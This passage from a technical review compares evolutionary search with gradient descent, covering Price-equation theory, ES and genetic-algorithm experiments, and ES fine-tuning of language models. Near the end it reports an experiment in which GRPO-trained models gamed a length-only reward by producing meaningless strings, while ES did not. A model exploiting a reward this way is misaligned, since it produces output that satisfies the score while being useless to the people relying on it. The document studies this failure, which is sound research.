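Grimmer also derives gradient ascent from a model of asexual reproduction. Each genome is a list of continuous numbers, fitness does not depend on what other organisms do, and mutation adds a variance of μ² to each number in every generation. If the spread of genomes is small, their average moves each generation by the variance times the gradient of log fitness, so the variance acts as the step size. A lineage that starts from one individual has no variation, so its average does not move at first.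 Over the next three generations, it moves by μ², 2μ² and then 3μ² times the gradient as mutations accumulate.

The growing variance would eventually make the approximation fail, so Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the lineage in each generation. The random choice adds genetic drift, which is change due to chance instead of selection. If the variance stays constant, the drift in each generation must have a variance of μ², the same amount that mutation adds. Grimmer applies this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which calculates each gradient from a small random batch of training data. Grimmer argues that SGD becomes a valid simulation of Darwinian evolution when the right amount of drift is added, which is not done in ordinary training.

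According to Grimmer, *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, by Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, starts from an established population-genetics model and shows that evolutionary algorithms based on it match SGD in a limit.

Grimmer concludes that evolution is gradient-based, and attributes its gradient-free reputation to engineers, who mostly use evolution when they have no gradient. The equations support this as a description of where a large population goes, but organisms can still obtain the gradient only by living, dying and reproducing in different numbers. A backward pass calculates the gradient from a single network, whereas a population needs many variants with different fitness to produce the same average movement. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh that movement.

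### One formula for every learner

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and places natural selection, Bayesian updating and most machine-learning algorithms under one formula. The starting point is the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in mean trait = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change from parent to offspring)

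Fitness here is relative, so its average is 1. Suppose half a population has a trait value of 1 and a fitness of 0.5, and the other half has a trait value of 3 and a fitness of 1.5. In the next generation, a quarter have the value 1 and three quarters have 3, so the mean rises from 2 to 2.5. The covariance is 0.5, which accounts for the whole change. If every offspring also had a value 0.1 below its parent's, the second part would be −0.1 and the mean would rise by only 0.4.

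The Price equation makes no assumptions about biology. It is a bookkeeping identity, true of any set of numbers whose weights change. Frank rewrites the covariance as a slope times a variance. In the example, relative fitness rises by 0.5 for each unit of the trait and the variance is 1, which again gives 0.5. With several traits, the slopes form a list and the variances form a table, as in Lande's equation. The general formula is:

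change = M × f + b + ξ

- The force, f, pushes towards better performance. It is usually the gradient, or the slope of fitness against each trait.
- The metric, M, rescales the force, so that the same slope can produce a large change in one direction and a small one in another.
- The bias, b, covers systematic changes that do not come from the current force, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps.
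- The noise, ξ, is random movement that averages to zero.

Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, follows the same arithmetic, with hypotheses in place of organisms and the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis in place of fitness. Suppose someone thinks an unknown quantity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and then sees data that are three times as likely if it is 3. The probabilities become a quarter and three quarters, and the average estimate rises from 2 to 2.5.

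Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, needs all the terms. It keeps a running average of past gradients and takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large or erratic.

| Process | Force | Metric | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness against each trait | Covariances of the traits | Changes from parent to offspring | Chance |
| SGD | Gradient | One step size for all weights | None | Random choice of data |
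| Adam | Current gradient | Step size adjusted for each weight | Momentum from past gradients | Random choice of data |

The table also shows where the processes differ. A population's metric depends on the variation among its members, whereas a programmer can freely choose the metric for SGD or Adam. Frank notes that strong selection removes variation in the favoured direction, which slows further change until mutation or some other process restores it. To include a single network in the formula, Frank shrinks the population to a point, so that the slopes of fitness become ordinary gradients. The covariances then become zero, and the programmer's chosen step size has to replace them.

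Frank's version of Lande's equation uses the covariances of the traits themselves, while Grimmer's uses the genetic covariances. This matters when some of the variation comes from causes such as diet or injury. Frank's version gives the change that selection makes to the average traits of surviving adults, but offspring inherit only the genetic part of that change.

Changing only the metric can change the outcome of learning. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) compares two ways of adjusting the shares of competing types. Natural gradient ascent, which measures distance by how much the shares change, reproduces the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in which each type grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. The other method is ordinary gradient ascent on the numbers that set the shares. Suppose two equally good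 types have shares of 20% and 40%, and a worse type has the remaining 40%. Both methods eliminate the worse type. Under the replicator equation, the good types keep their ratio of 1 to 2 and finish with one third and two thirds. Under ordinary gradient ascent, the more common good type grows faster because it is more common, and it finishes with more than two thirds.

Frank himself describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Grimmer objects that it can classify an algorithm but cannot identify a biological mechanism that would carry it out, or show whether one exists. The formula also fits almost any procedure, even one that made a network steadily worse, with all the damage counted as bias. Frank's law is useful for comparing algorithms term by term, but since it would hold for nearly any two learners, the fact that it holds for evolution and SGD is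 not evidence that they behave alike.

### Conditions for equivalence, and objections to them

Claims of equivalence carry more weight when they depend on conditions that could fail. The one-network result turns out not to need the physicists' acceptance rule. Suppose an organism leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and only one of them founds the next generation. The average step points along the gradient for any selection rule that gives the mutant a better chance the greater its advantage, under six conditions:

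- Fitness depends only on the genome, and the relationship never changes.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers with a fixed length.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
- Only one mutant competes with its parent type at a time.
- Organisms do not combine genes from two parents or pick them up from neighbours.

The reason is symmetry. If mutations have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step must point along it. Critics regard this as a weakness because nearly any search that compares scores within a tiny, symmetrical neighbourhood will follow the gradient on average, so the result does not show any special similarity between evolution and SGD.

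Living things don't fully meet any of the conditions, but breaking some of them only partly weakens the match with gradient descent. If mutations are larger in some directions than in others, the average step tilts towards those directions. In Whitelam and colleagues' formula, doubling the standard deviation of the mutations to one weight makes that weight move four times as fast for the same slope, as long as β is finite.

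Recombination, the mixing of genes from different parents, can make the result hold for large populations. If genes mix thoroughly, each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. Many mutations can then circulate at once, and the sum of those that spread still points along the gradient on average. The argument depends on mutations being so small that none alters the effect of another, but genes in real genomes often interact.

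Thorough mixing also rules out speciation, in which a population splits into groups that no longer interbreed. Defenders of the equivalence accept this but consider it irrelevant to training neural networks, which have no species. Critics reply that a population of networks without mixing would split readily. This can happen at a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, because members of a population spread across it will move down opposite sides. The two-weight network has a saddle point at (0, 0), where the runs described earlier separated. After many such splits, a population resembles a collection of separate gradient-descent runs, and the equivalence can hold for each branch but not for the whole population, whose average no longer describes any of them.

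The noise also differs. Suppose two weights have average slopes of zero, but every training example pushes both up or both down. SGD will move the two weights together because its noise comes from the examples, whereas symmetrical mutations will move them independently. Defenders answer that a richer model of evolution would include changing environments, which could push several traits at once. Grimmer's model includes fitness that varies between generations, and this produces noisy gradients much like those of SGD. The reply therefore has some merit, but it needs assumptions that the simple proof lacks.

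Defenders and critics of the analogy also disagree about step size. In the simple model, the selection rule determines how the length of the average step depends on the slope, whereas SGD multiplies the gradient by a number the programmer chose. Defenders consider this difference minor, since Adam and other standard methods also rescale their steps. Critics point out that developers keep inventing such variants because the choice affects both how fast a network trains and which solution it reaches.

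The assumption of fixed fitness may be the hardest to repair, because an organism's success often depends on what others are doing. When males are scarce, for example, parents who produce more sons gain an advantage, which disappears once males become common. Selection then maintains a balance instead of climbing a fixed slope. A closer parallel in machine learning is self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself and every improvement makes its opponents harder to beat. Defenders of the equivalence accept this comparison and claim only that natural selection resembles SGD over small changes.

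### Speed and the number of trials

Even when every condition holds, the proofs establish only the average direction of movement. That direction matches the gradient exactly only in the limit as mutations shrink to zero, and smaller mutations make less progress per trial. Halving the size of the mutations doubles the number of trials needed to cover a given distance when β is infinite, and quadruples it when β is finite. Gradient descent doesn't have this trade-off between following the gradient accurately and moving quickly, at least until its steps are long enough for curvature to matter.

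With larger steps, the two methods behave differently, and selection can do better. A search with β infinite would have rejected the oversized gradient step that raised the two-weight network's loss from 1 to 36, because it tests each change before keeping it. This test measures the combined effect of slope and curvature over the whole distance moved.

Testing mutations takes many trials. With β infinite, the average progress per trial is about 0.4σ, while the random movement across all d weights is typically σ√(d/2). As with evolution strategies, progress builds up faster than random movement over repeated steps. On a straight slope it catches up after about 3d trials, or about three billion for a network with a billion weights. How much the random movement harms the search depends on the effective dimension of the task, but the equivalence proofs hold for any effective dimension.

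## Experiments on small networks in games, robot control and image recognition

In theory, gradient descent could be up to d times as efficient as evolutionary search, depending on how many directions in weight space matter. In 2017 and 2018, several groups measured the difference on networks with up to a few million weights. Most of them compared evolutionary search with reinforcement learning and found the two surprisingly close. On image recognition, where backpropagation can compute the slopes of the loss exactly, evolutionary search needed thousands of times as much computation as gradient descent.

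Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) recalled a common belief that evolution worked poorly on networks with more than about 10,000 weights, in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Salimans and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI undermined that belief by training networks with about a million weights.

### Evolution strategies on 1,440 processor cores

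Many processors can score the copies in an ES population at the same time. Combining the results is harder, because each perturbation contains one number for every weight in the network. Policy-gradient methods have the same problem, since their workers must exchange whole gradients. Salimans and colleagues avoided it by using shared random seeds. A seed is a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time.

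1. Every worker starts with the same weights and knows every other worker's seed.
2. Each worker generates a perturbation from its own seed, plays one episode with the perturbed network and gets a score.
3. It sends the other workers only the score.
4. Each worker regenerates all the perturbations from the seeds, calculates the score-weighted average and makes the same update.

Each worker sends one number per episode, the score, instead of a million. Salimans and colleagues also replaced the scores with ranks so that one extreme score could not dominate an update.

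ES learns nothing from perturbations that leave the score unchanged. In some Atari games, the perturbed networks tended to choose one action regardless of what was on the screen. Rescaling the signals inside the network, using statistics from a fixed set of game images, made its choices more varied. ES was unreliable without changes like this.

The first set of tests compared ES with TRPO (trust region policy optimization) on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. TRPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the robot's behaviour. Both methods trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which have several thousand weights. TRPO ran for 5 million time steps. The table gives the number of steps ES needed to make the same progress, divided by the number TRPO needed.

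| Task | 25% of TRPO's progress | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 0.53 | 3.64 | 6.05 | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.41 | 5.69 | 8.02 | 7.88 |

ES reached the first quarter of TRPO's progress with less data on all six tasks, but it matched TRPO's final score with less data on only three. On Hopper and Walker2d, where the robot has to move forward without falling over, ES needed seven to eight times as much data as TRPO. For the swimming and hopping tasks, Salimans and colleagues helped ES by limiting each action to ten fixed settings instead of a continuous range, which made the perturbed networks behave more differently from one another.

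An eightfold disadvantage is far smaller than the several-thousandfold one that the worst-case theory allows for networks of this size, but the theory is for a comparison with exact gradients, which TRPO does not have.

The second set of tests compared ES with A3C on 51 Atari 2600 games, with the screen image as input. A3C is a policy-gradient method that plays many games in parallel and learns a value function. ES trained on 1 billion frames of each game and A3C on 320 million. ES scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. Salimans and colleagues estimated that ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most games.

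Each method beat the other by a wide margin on some games, which the count of wins does not show. ES scored 9.5 on Breakout to A3C's 552, but 11,200 on Kangaroo to A3C's 106. Neither method made progress on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key before earning any reward. In their blog post about the results, Salimans and colleagues explained that random actions occasionally reach the key, but a network with random weights almost never does.

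One test on the game Pong supported the argument that ES works well with long episodes. The network chose an action every frame, or every second, third or fourth frame, so the number of decisions per game varied by up to a factor of four. ES learned about equally fast in each case.

### Data, computation and elapsed time

"Efficiency" in these experiments can refer to sample efficiency, total computation or elapsed time. Sample efficiency concerns how much data a method needs, measured for example in game frames or simulator steps. Total computation is the amount of arithmetic, which researchers often approximate by multiplying processor cores by the hours they run. Elapsed time is how long the researcher waits for a result.

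On Atari, ES used about three times as much data as A3C but roughly the same amount of computation. It ran on 720 cores for an hour (720 core-hours), whereas A3C ran on 32 cores for a day (768 core-hours). ES could process more frames with the same computation because it had no backward pass and no value function to train.

The hardest robot task was Humanoid, in which a simulated human body learns to walk. ES took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores, about as long as reinforcement learning. On 1,440 cores it took 10 minutes. Using 80 times as many cores made training about 66 times faster, while total computation rose from 197 core-hours to 240. This speedup is evidence that ES divides well among processors, but not that it learns more from each trial.

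*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) has a table of similar computation figures for Atari games. The table includes the paper's own genetic algorithm and DQN, which trains a network to predict the future reward from each possible action and learns repeatedly from stored experience. It counts a forward pass as one network operation and a backward pass as two.

| Method | Game frames | Network operations | Elapsed time |
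|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 1.25 billion | 7 to 10 days |
| ES | 1 billion | 250 million | About 1 hour on 720 cores |
| Genetic algorithm | 1 billion | 250 million | About 1 hour on 720 cores, or 4 hours on one desktop computer |

DQN used a fifth of the data but five times the computation. Which method is more efficient depends on which resource is scarce. A physical robot produces data slowly and wears out, so sample efficiency matters most. A simulated game can easily produce a billion frames, so a researcher may care more about how long training takes.

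Adding processors eventually stops helping because some episodes last much longer than others, and workers that finish early sit idle until the next update. Salimans and colleagues therefore cut off long episodes, for example at twice the average length, which keeps the processors busy at least half the time. Allen, Raisbeck and Lee (2022), in *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this biases the search, because ES then has complete scores only for the shorter episodes. They proposed letting workers run continuously and correcting for scores that came from perturbations of older weights.

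Combining the perturbations also takes time. When Zhang and colleagues used one central machine to average 10,000 perturbations of a network with 3.3 million weights, each update took about 90 seconds. They cut this to 1.4 seconds by changing only 5,000 weights in each copy of the network, but then needed 50,000 copies to reach the same accuracy.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

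Such and colleagues classed ES as a gradient method because it estimates a gradient and follows it. To find out whether selection could work without a gradient, they tested a very simple genetic algorithm. It kept a population of 1,000 networks, chose the best 20 as parents and made each child by adding random noise to one parent's weights, without crossover. It also carried the best network over unchanged. Each network had more than four million weights, the most that anyone had trained with a traditional genetic algorithm.

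Such and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm on 13 Atari games. They chose some because evolution strategies (ES) had done well or badly on them, and took the rest from the start of an alphabetical list. With a billion frames per game, the genetic algorithm outscored DQN, A3C and ES on six games each. With six billion frames, it outscored them on seven, seven and eight games respectively. Such and colleagues regarded these comparisons as preliminary because they had too few runs to establish which differences on individual games were significant.

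On Skiing and Venture, the best network in the first generation already beat DQN's final result, before any selection or mutation. Such and colleagues therefore ran a control that generated random networks for the same number of frames and kept the best. This random search beat DQN on three of the 13 games, ES on three and A3C on six. On Frostbite, where the player must jump between ice floes to build an igloo and then enter it, random search scored 1,164 and DQN scored 797.

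The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine of them, so selection helped. But as Such and colleagues concluded, when random search beats a leading method, the game is probably easier than researchers had assumed, or the method has a problem with that game. Matching DQN on games like these is weak evidence that a genetic algorithm can train large networks in general.

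Humanoid was a harder test that random guessing does not solve. A genetic algorithm with a population of 12,500 needed about 1,500 generations to pass the score that Salimans and colleagues counted as solving the task, while ES needed about 100. The genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long overall, and the networks it produced walked slightly worse. Such and colleagues could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that ES uses the score of every copy to choose its direction, while the genetic algorithm discards about 95% of its networks each generation.

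In another experiment, a simulated robot had to find its way through a maze. Its reward rose as its straight-line distance to the goal fell, so following the reward led it into dead ends. ES, DQN, a relative of A3C and the ordinary genetic algorithm all got stuck. A version of the genetic algorithm that used novelty search, which ignored the reward and selected networks for ending up in new places, found the goal. Novelty search is easy to add to a genetic algorithm, but Such and colleagues noted that researchers could also add exploration techniques to the other methods.

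### Random search with linear controllers

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, replaced the neural networks in the robot tasks with linear controllers. These have no hidden units, so each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. Humanoid has 376 readings and 17 motors, so its linear controller has 6,392 weights. The network defined by the settings that Salimans and colleagues released for the task has about 167,000.

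The search used mirrored pairs of perturbations, as ES does, but it also divided each update by the spread of the scores, rescaled the sensor readings to a common range, and could ignore perturbations for which both copies scored badly. The table shows how many million simulator steps each method needed to reach the same score.

| Task | Random search, linear controller | ES, neural network | TRPO, neural network |
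|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Hopper | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| Walker2d | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

Random search needed less data than ES on all four tasks and less than TRPO on three. On Humanoid it used 12 to 17 core-hours, while ES used 197 to 240. Since a weighted sum can control these robots, the benchmark does not test whether a method can train a large network. The good results of ES on these tasks are therefore weaker evidence that it scales to large networks than they first appeared.

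The tasks also suit searches that perturb weights. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), a response to this work, points out that randomly exploring actions can mean searching 6,000 dimensions, compared with 17 when exploring weights. Vemula and colleagues found that perturbing the weights works best when episodes are long and controllers are small.

Mania and colleagues criticized how their whole field, themselves included, measured sample efficiency. Most papers reported three to six runs of each method. When Mania and colleagues repeated their search 100 times with different random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the six tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Researchers also tuned their settings on the same task they used for the final measurement, and did not count the data used for tuning.

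A high score on the Humanoid task does not always mean that the simulated robot has learned to walk. The robot earns 5 points for every timestep it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 timesteps gives almost 5,000 points. Some researchers had treated a score of 2,500 or 5,280 as success. Salimans and colleagues set the threshold at 6,000, which the robot cannot reach by standing still.

### Newer rivals and faster simulators

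These rankings are now mostly of historical interest. Even in 2018, Mania and colleagues found a stronger competitor in soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning method that reuses old data. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, SAC scored about 11,500 and random search about 5,000. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies*, Majid, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2021) list data inefficiency as the main limitation of OpenAI's form of ES, which discards its trials after each update. They explain that methods like SAC are more data-efficient because they can learn from the same experience repeatedly.

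Evolutionary methods have improved in the same way. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one variant of ES that reuses earlier trials and another that concentrates its perturbations in directions suggested by past gradient estimates. Both learned faster than TRPO and its successor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), on several MuJoCo tasks. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a hybrid of policy gradients and evolution that improved sample efficiency on Breakout, one of the games on which plain ES had done worst.

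More recent experiments use stronger baselines and control the amount of data more carefully. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) compares evolved networks with PPO and SAC, giving each method 10 million steps. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) tests whether ES reaches a quarter of the best possible reward sooner than DQN or PPO, and whether it is useful as a first stage before them. This is reasonable to test because ES had an early lead over TRPO in 2017.

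The time comparisons are also dated. In 2017, ES was fast because it spread simulations over many ordinary processors, which was awkward for methods that had to exchange gradients. *Beyond Speedups* (2026) describes Brax, a robot simulator that runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors and similar chips. PPO, random search and ES can all use it, so fast training no longer requires a method suited to a cluster of 1,440 cores.

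### Image recognition, where the gradient is exact

None of the experiments with games and robots compared ES with a method that had the exact gradient of its objective. Policy gradients are noisy estimates too, so a ratio of 8 between ES and TRPO does not show how much less efficient either is than an exact gradient.

Salimans and colleagues reported from preliminary tests that evolution strategies could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at recognising images of MNIST digits. They wrote that their findings did not directly affect tasks like this, where the correct answers are known.

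Zhang and colleagues used ES to train a network with 3,274,634 weights on batches of 50 images. At every step they also calculated the gradient by backpropagation, without using it to update the network, and measured its correlation with the ES update. A correlation of 100% would mean that the ES update pointed exactly along the gradient.

With 10,000 copies, the correlation was 3.9% and hardly changed during training. For a network of this size, the theoretical formula for alignment also gives 3.9% if the copies come in mirrored pairs, which provide 5,000 separate directions. It gives 5.5% if all 10,000 perturbations are independent.

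After 2,000 updates, ES recognised 96.99% of the test images correctly and gradient descent recognised 98.69%. The ES result is good given how poorly its updates aligned with the gradient, although ES made more than twice as many errors as gradient descent. Each ES update also took roughly 3,300 times as much computation, since it required 10,000 forward passes on the batch, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of about three.

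On MNIST, ES needed more computation but not more images, because every copy could use the same batch of 50. In a game, a larger population needs more data as well as more computation, because each copy has to play its own episode.

Testing much larger populations directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhang and colleagues built a substitute that needed less. They took the gradient from backpropagation and added random noise until its correlation with the original gradient matched that of ES. When they used the same batches of images, the substitute's learning curve was almost identical to that of ES, including most of the small ups and downs. At least with small perturbations, ES therefore behaves like gradient descent with a lot of added noise.

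The substitute allowed them to estimate how many copies ES would need to match gradient descent after 40,000 updates:

| Method | Correlation with the gradient | Copies per update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 100% | None | 99.11% |
| Substitute for a large ES population | 20% | About 274,000 | 98.99% |
| Substitute for a smaller ES population | 4% | About 10,000 | 98.39% |

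Zhang and colleagues considered a correlation of 20% close enough to count as equivalent. Raising the correlation about fivefold required about 27 times as many copies, as expected if it grows with the square root of the number of copies. With that many copies, each update takes about 90,000 times as much computation as backpropagation.

Zhang and colleagues also used these results to explain why ES had done so well in games. If a correlation of 4% is enough for 97% accuracy on MNIST, a poor estimate of the gradient can still train a network. In reinforcement learning, gradient descent also relies on a poor estimate, and a larger population can improve the ES estimate. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure correlations in any game, and they cautioned that MNIST might not be representative of other tasks with a similar number of weights.

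Finally, Zhang and colleagues tried to reach 99% accuracy with ES instead of the substitute. They switched to a smaller network with 28,938 weights and gave each copy its own random set of images, which had improved accuracy slightly in an earlier test. With 10,000 copies per update, accuracy levelled off at about 98.7%. With 50,000 it reached 99%, which they believed no evolutionary method had done before. This took more copies per update than the network had weights. On a fixed set of images, changing one weight at a time would have given a close estimate of every slope in 28,939 runs.

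## Experiments on fine-tuning large language models

Zhang and colleagues used ES to train a network with 3.3 million weights on images of digits, scoring 10,000 perturbed copies before each update. Equally accurate updates to a language model with 3 billion weights would take about 9 million copies. In 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab fine-tuned models of this size with only 30 copies per update. On one arithmetic task, their models did better than models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

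The models' starting weights seem to explain much of the result. Gradient descent had already trained all of these models on large amounts of text, so ES only had to adjust them.

### MeZO and its two forward passes

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, fine-tuned language models with even fewer trials. Their method, MeZO, uses a single mirrored pair of perturbations for each update:

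1. Pick a batch of training examples and a random seed.
2. Generate a perturbation from the seed, add it to the weights and measure the loss.
3. Subtract the perturbation twice, which gives the mirror-image copy, and measure the loss again.
4. Restore the original weights and calculate the slope between the two losses.
5. Regenerate the perturbation from the seed and move every weight by its random number times the slope, in the direction that lowers the loss.

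MeZO takes much less memory than backpropagation because it stores only the seed and two losses in addition to the weights. Salimans and colleagues earlier used seeds in a similar way to reduce communication between processors.

In a model with a billion weights, the alignment between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.00003. Malladi and colleagues contrasted their result with theoretical lower bounds, which suggest that a method that uses random directions can slow down in proportion to the number of weights.

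MeZO did not displace gradient descent. According to the Cognizant researchers, it greatly reduced memory use but performed no better than other methods. *CurvZO*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Chen and Tang on the same family of methods, reports that training is still typically slow or unstable because the gradient estimates are so noisy.

### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied ES to all the weights of models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. They posted the first version of the paper in September 2025 and presented the work in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their slides list two main surprises, that ES can work with billions of weights at all and that it needed a population of only 30.

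The algorithm is simpler than the one Salimans and colleagues used. It makes 30 copies of the model and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.001 to every weight. Each copy answers the same training questions. The algorithm then standardises the 30 scores and updates the model:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × noise)

The step size, α, was 0.0005 in the main experiments. Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out refinements such as mirrored pairs, ranked scores and the Adam optimiser.

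A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking at random from the most likely tokens. In these experiments, each copy always picked the most likely token, so it would give the same answers each time, and any difference between two scores came from the weights. To save memory, the program perturbed the weights one layer at a time, and after the test it regenerated the noise from its seed and subtracted it.

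The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The model received one reward for the whole answer and none for individual steps. In an example from the paper, a correct answer in the right format earned 1.1 points, apparently 1 for the answer and 0.1 for the format.

Each run used 200 training problems and made 500 updates. In total, it tested 15,000 copies of the model and scored 3 million answers. Qiu and colleagues then measured final accuracy on 2,000 other problems.

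The experiments compared ES with PPO and with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), another policy-gradient method. GRPO samples several answers to each question, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. The group average replaces the value function that PPO has to train. All the methods used the same total number of scored answers.

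The first version of the paper used one implementation of PPO and one of GRPO, with groups of 8 and 30 answers. The current version adds two stronger baselines from VERL, a library that Qiu and colleagues describe as production-ready. One is a second GRPO implementation, and the other is Dr.GRPO, a variant that changes how the algorithm scales scores and accounts for answer length. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

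| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best original baseline | Best baseline overall | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

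ES came first on all seven models, but the stronger baselines cut its average lead from about 14 percentage points to 7. On the smallest Qwen model, the lead fell from 13.9 points to 0.9, so nearly all of the original gap came from weak baselines.

More tuning of the baselines might narrow the gap further. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings per model for the original baselines, but their appendix lists only standard default settings for the VERL baselines. ES used the same settings for every model, which is a practical advantage if this approach also works on other tasks.

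The first version also claimed that ES needed less than 20% as many samples as reinforcement learning. The current version omits that claim but still reports that ES was ahead throughout training on every model, so ES was more sample-efficient than these baselines on this task. Comparing the methods at equal sample counts does not give reinforcement learning less computation, because it runs backward passes as well as generating answers. However, Hoy and colleagues later compared ES with GRPO on a newer model and found them almost level. The evidence better supports rough parity between ES and reinforcement learning than a general advantage for ES.

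### Mathematics, puzzles and short answers

The results on mathematics also suggest that ES and reinforcement learning perform about equally well. Qiu and colleagues used ES to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They compared the fine-tuned model on five benchmarks with three published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over the benchmarks, the starting model solved about 27% of the problems, the reinforcement-learning models 41% to 50%, and three versions of the ES model 46% to 48%.

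These averages probably make ES look better than it is. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they used scores on the test benchmarks to choose which of the model versions saved during training to report. One of the three methods compared with ES also used different training data.

ES raised accuracy on two kinds of puzzle. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, where the model must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 2.5% to 69.5% on 4 × 4 Sudoku, although the paper's appendix gives the final figure as 66.5%. Qiu and colleagues did not train a model with reinforcement learning on either puzzle for comparison.

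Another experiment rewarded a model only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, so the model could earn the reward with short nonsense. GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour was too small. ES had no such penalty and did not produce nonsense in any reported run. Its average rewards also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008 over four runs, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

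Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES is less prone to reward hacking because it improves the average score of many nearby models. A trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights would not raise that average much. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment used only two training questions and eight test questions.

### Few directions that matter

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of their success to the way ES explores. GRPO makes a random choice at every token, so a long answer with a single reward at the end gives a noisy signal. ES instead draws its noise once for each copy of the model. Salimans and colleagues described the same advantage for long games.

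The length of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. If each token counts as a single-valued action, Vemula and colleagues' upper bounds for a 1,000-token answer favour perturbing the weights only in models with fewer than about a million weights. These models have billions, so the theory predicts that ES should do worse, unless most of the weights hardly matter.

Earlier research had found some evidence that few directions matter in fine-tuning. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked why gradient descent can adjust hundreds of millions of weights using only hundreds or thousands of examples. They found that fine-tuning can work about as well by adjusting a small set of numbers as by adjusting every weight separately. Each number moves many weights together along a fixed direction. Qiu and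 colleagues suggest that this may be why 30 copies are enough.

That finding alone does not explain why ES works. ES perturbs all the weights, so movement outside the small set of useful combinations must also do little harm. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, propose that it does little harm because the reward curves sharply in only a few directions, and that the number of such directions does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. If so, a larger model would not need a larger population.

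Part of their evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. With fixed settings, the reward rose quickly, peaked and then declined. This happened with ES at populations of 10, 20 and 30, and less clearly with GRPO. Ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data, cannot explain the decline, because the reward was measured on the training problems.

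Liang and colleagues reproduced the rise and later decline in reward in a simple model with 128 directions, of which 16 curve strongly and 112 have a twentieth of that curvature. Each update moves the weights part of the way towards the best point and adds random noise. The weights approach the best point quickly in the strongly curved directions, which raises the reward. The pull towards the best point is weak in the flatter directions, so noise builds up there for much longer and eventually lowers the reward. A larger population reduces the noise and therefore the decline.

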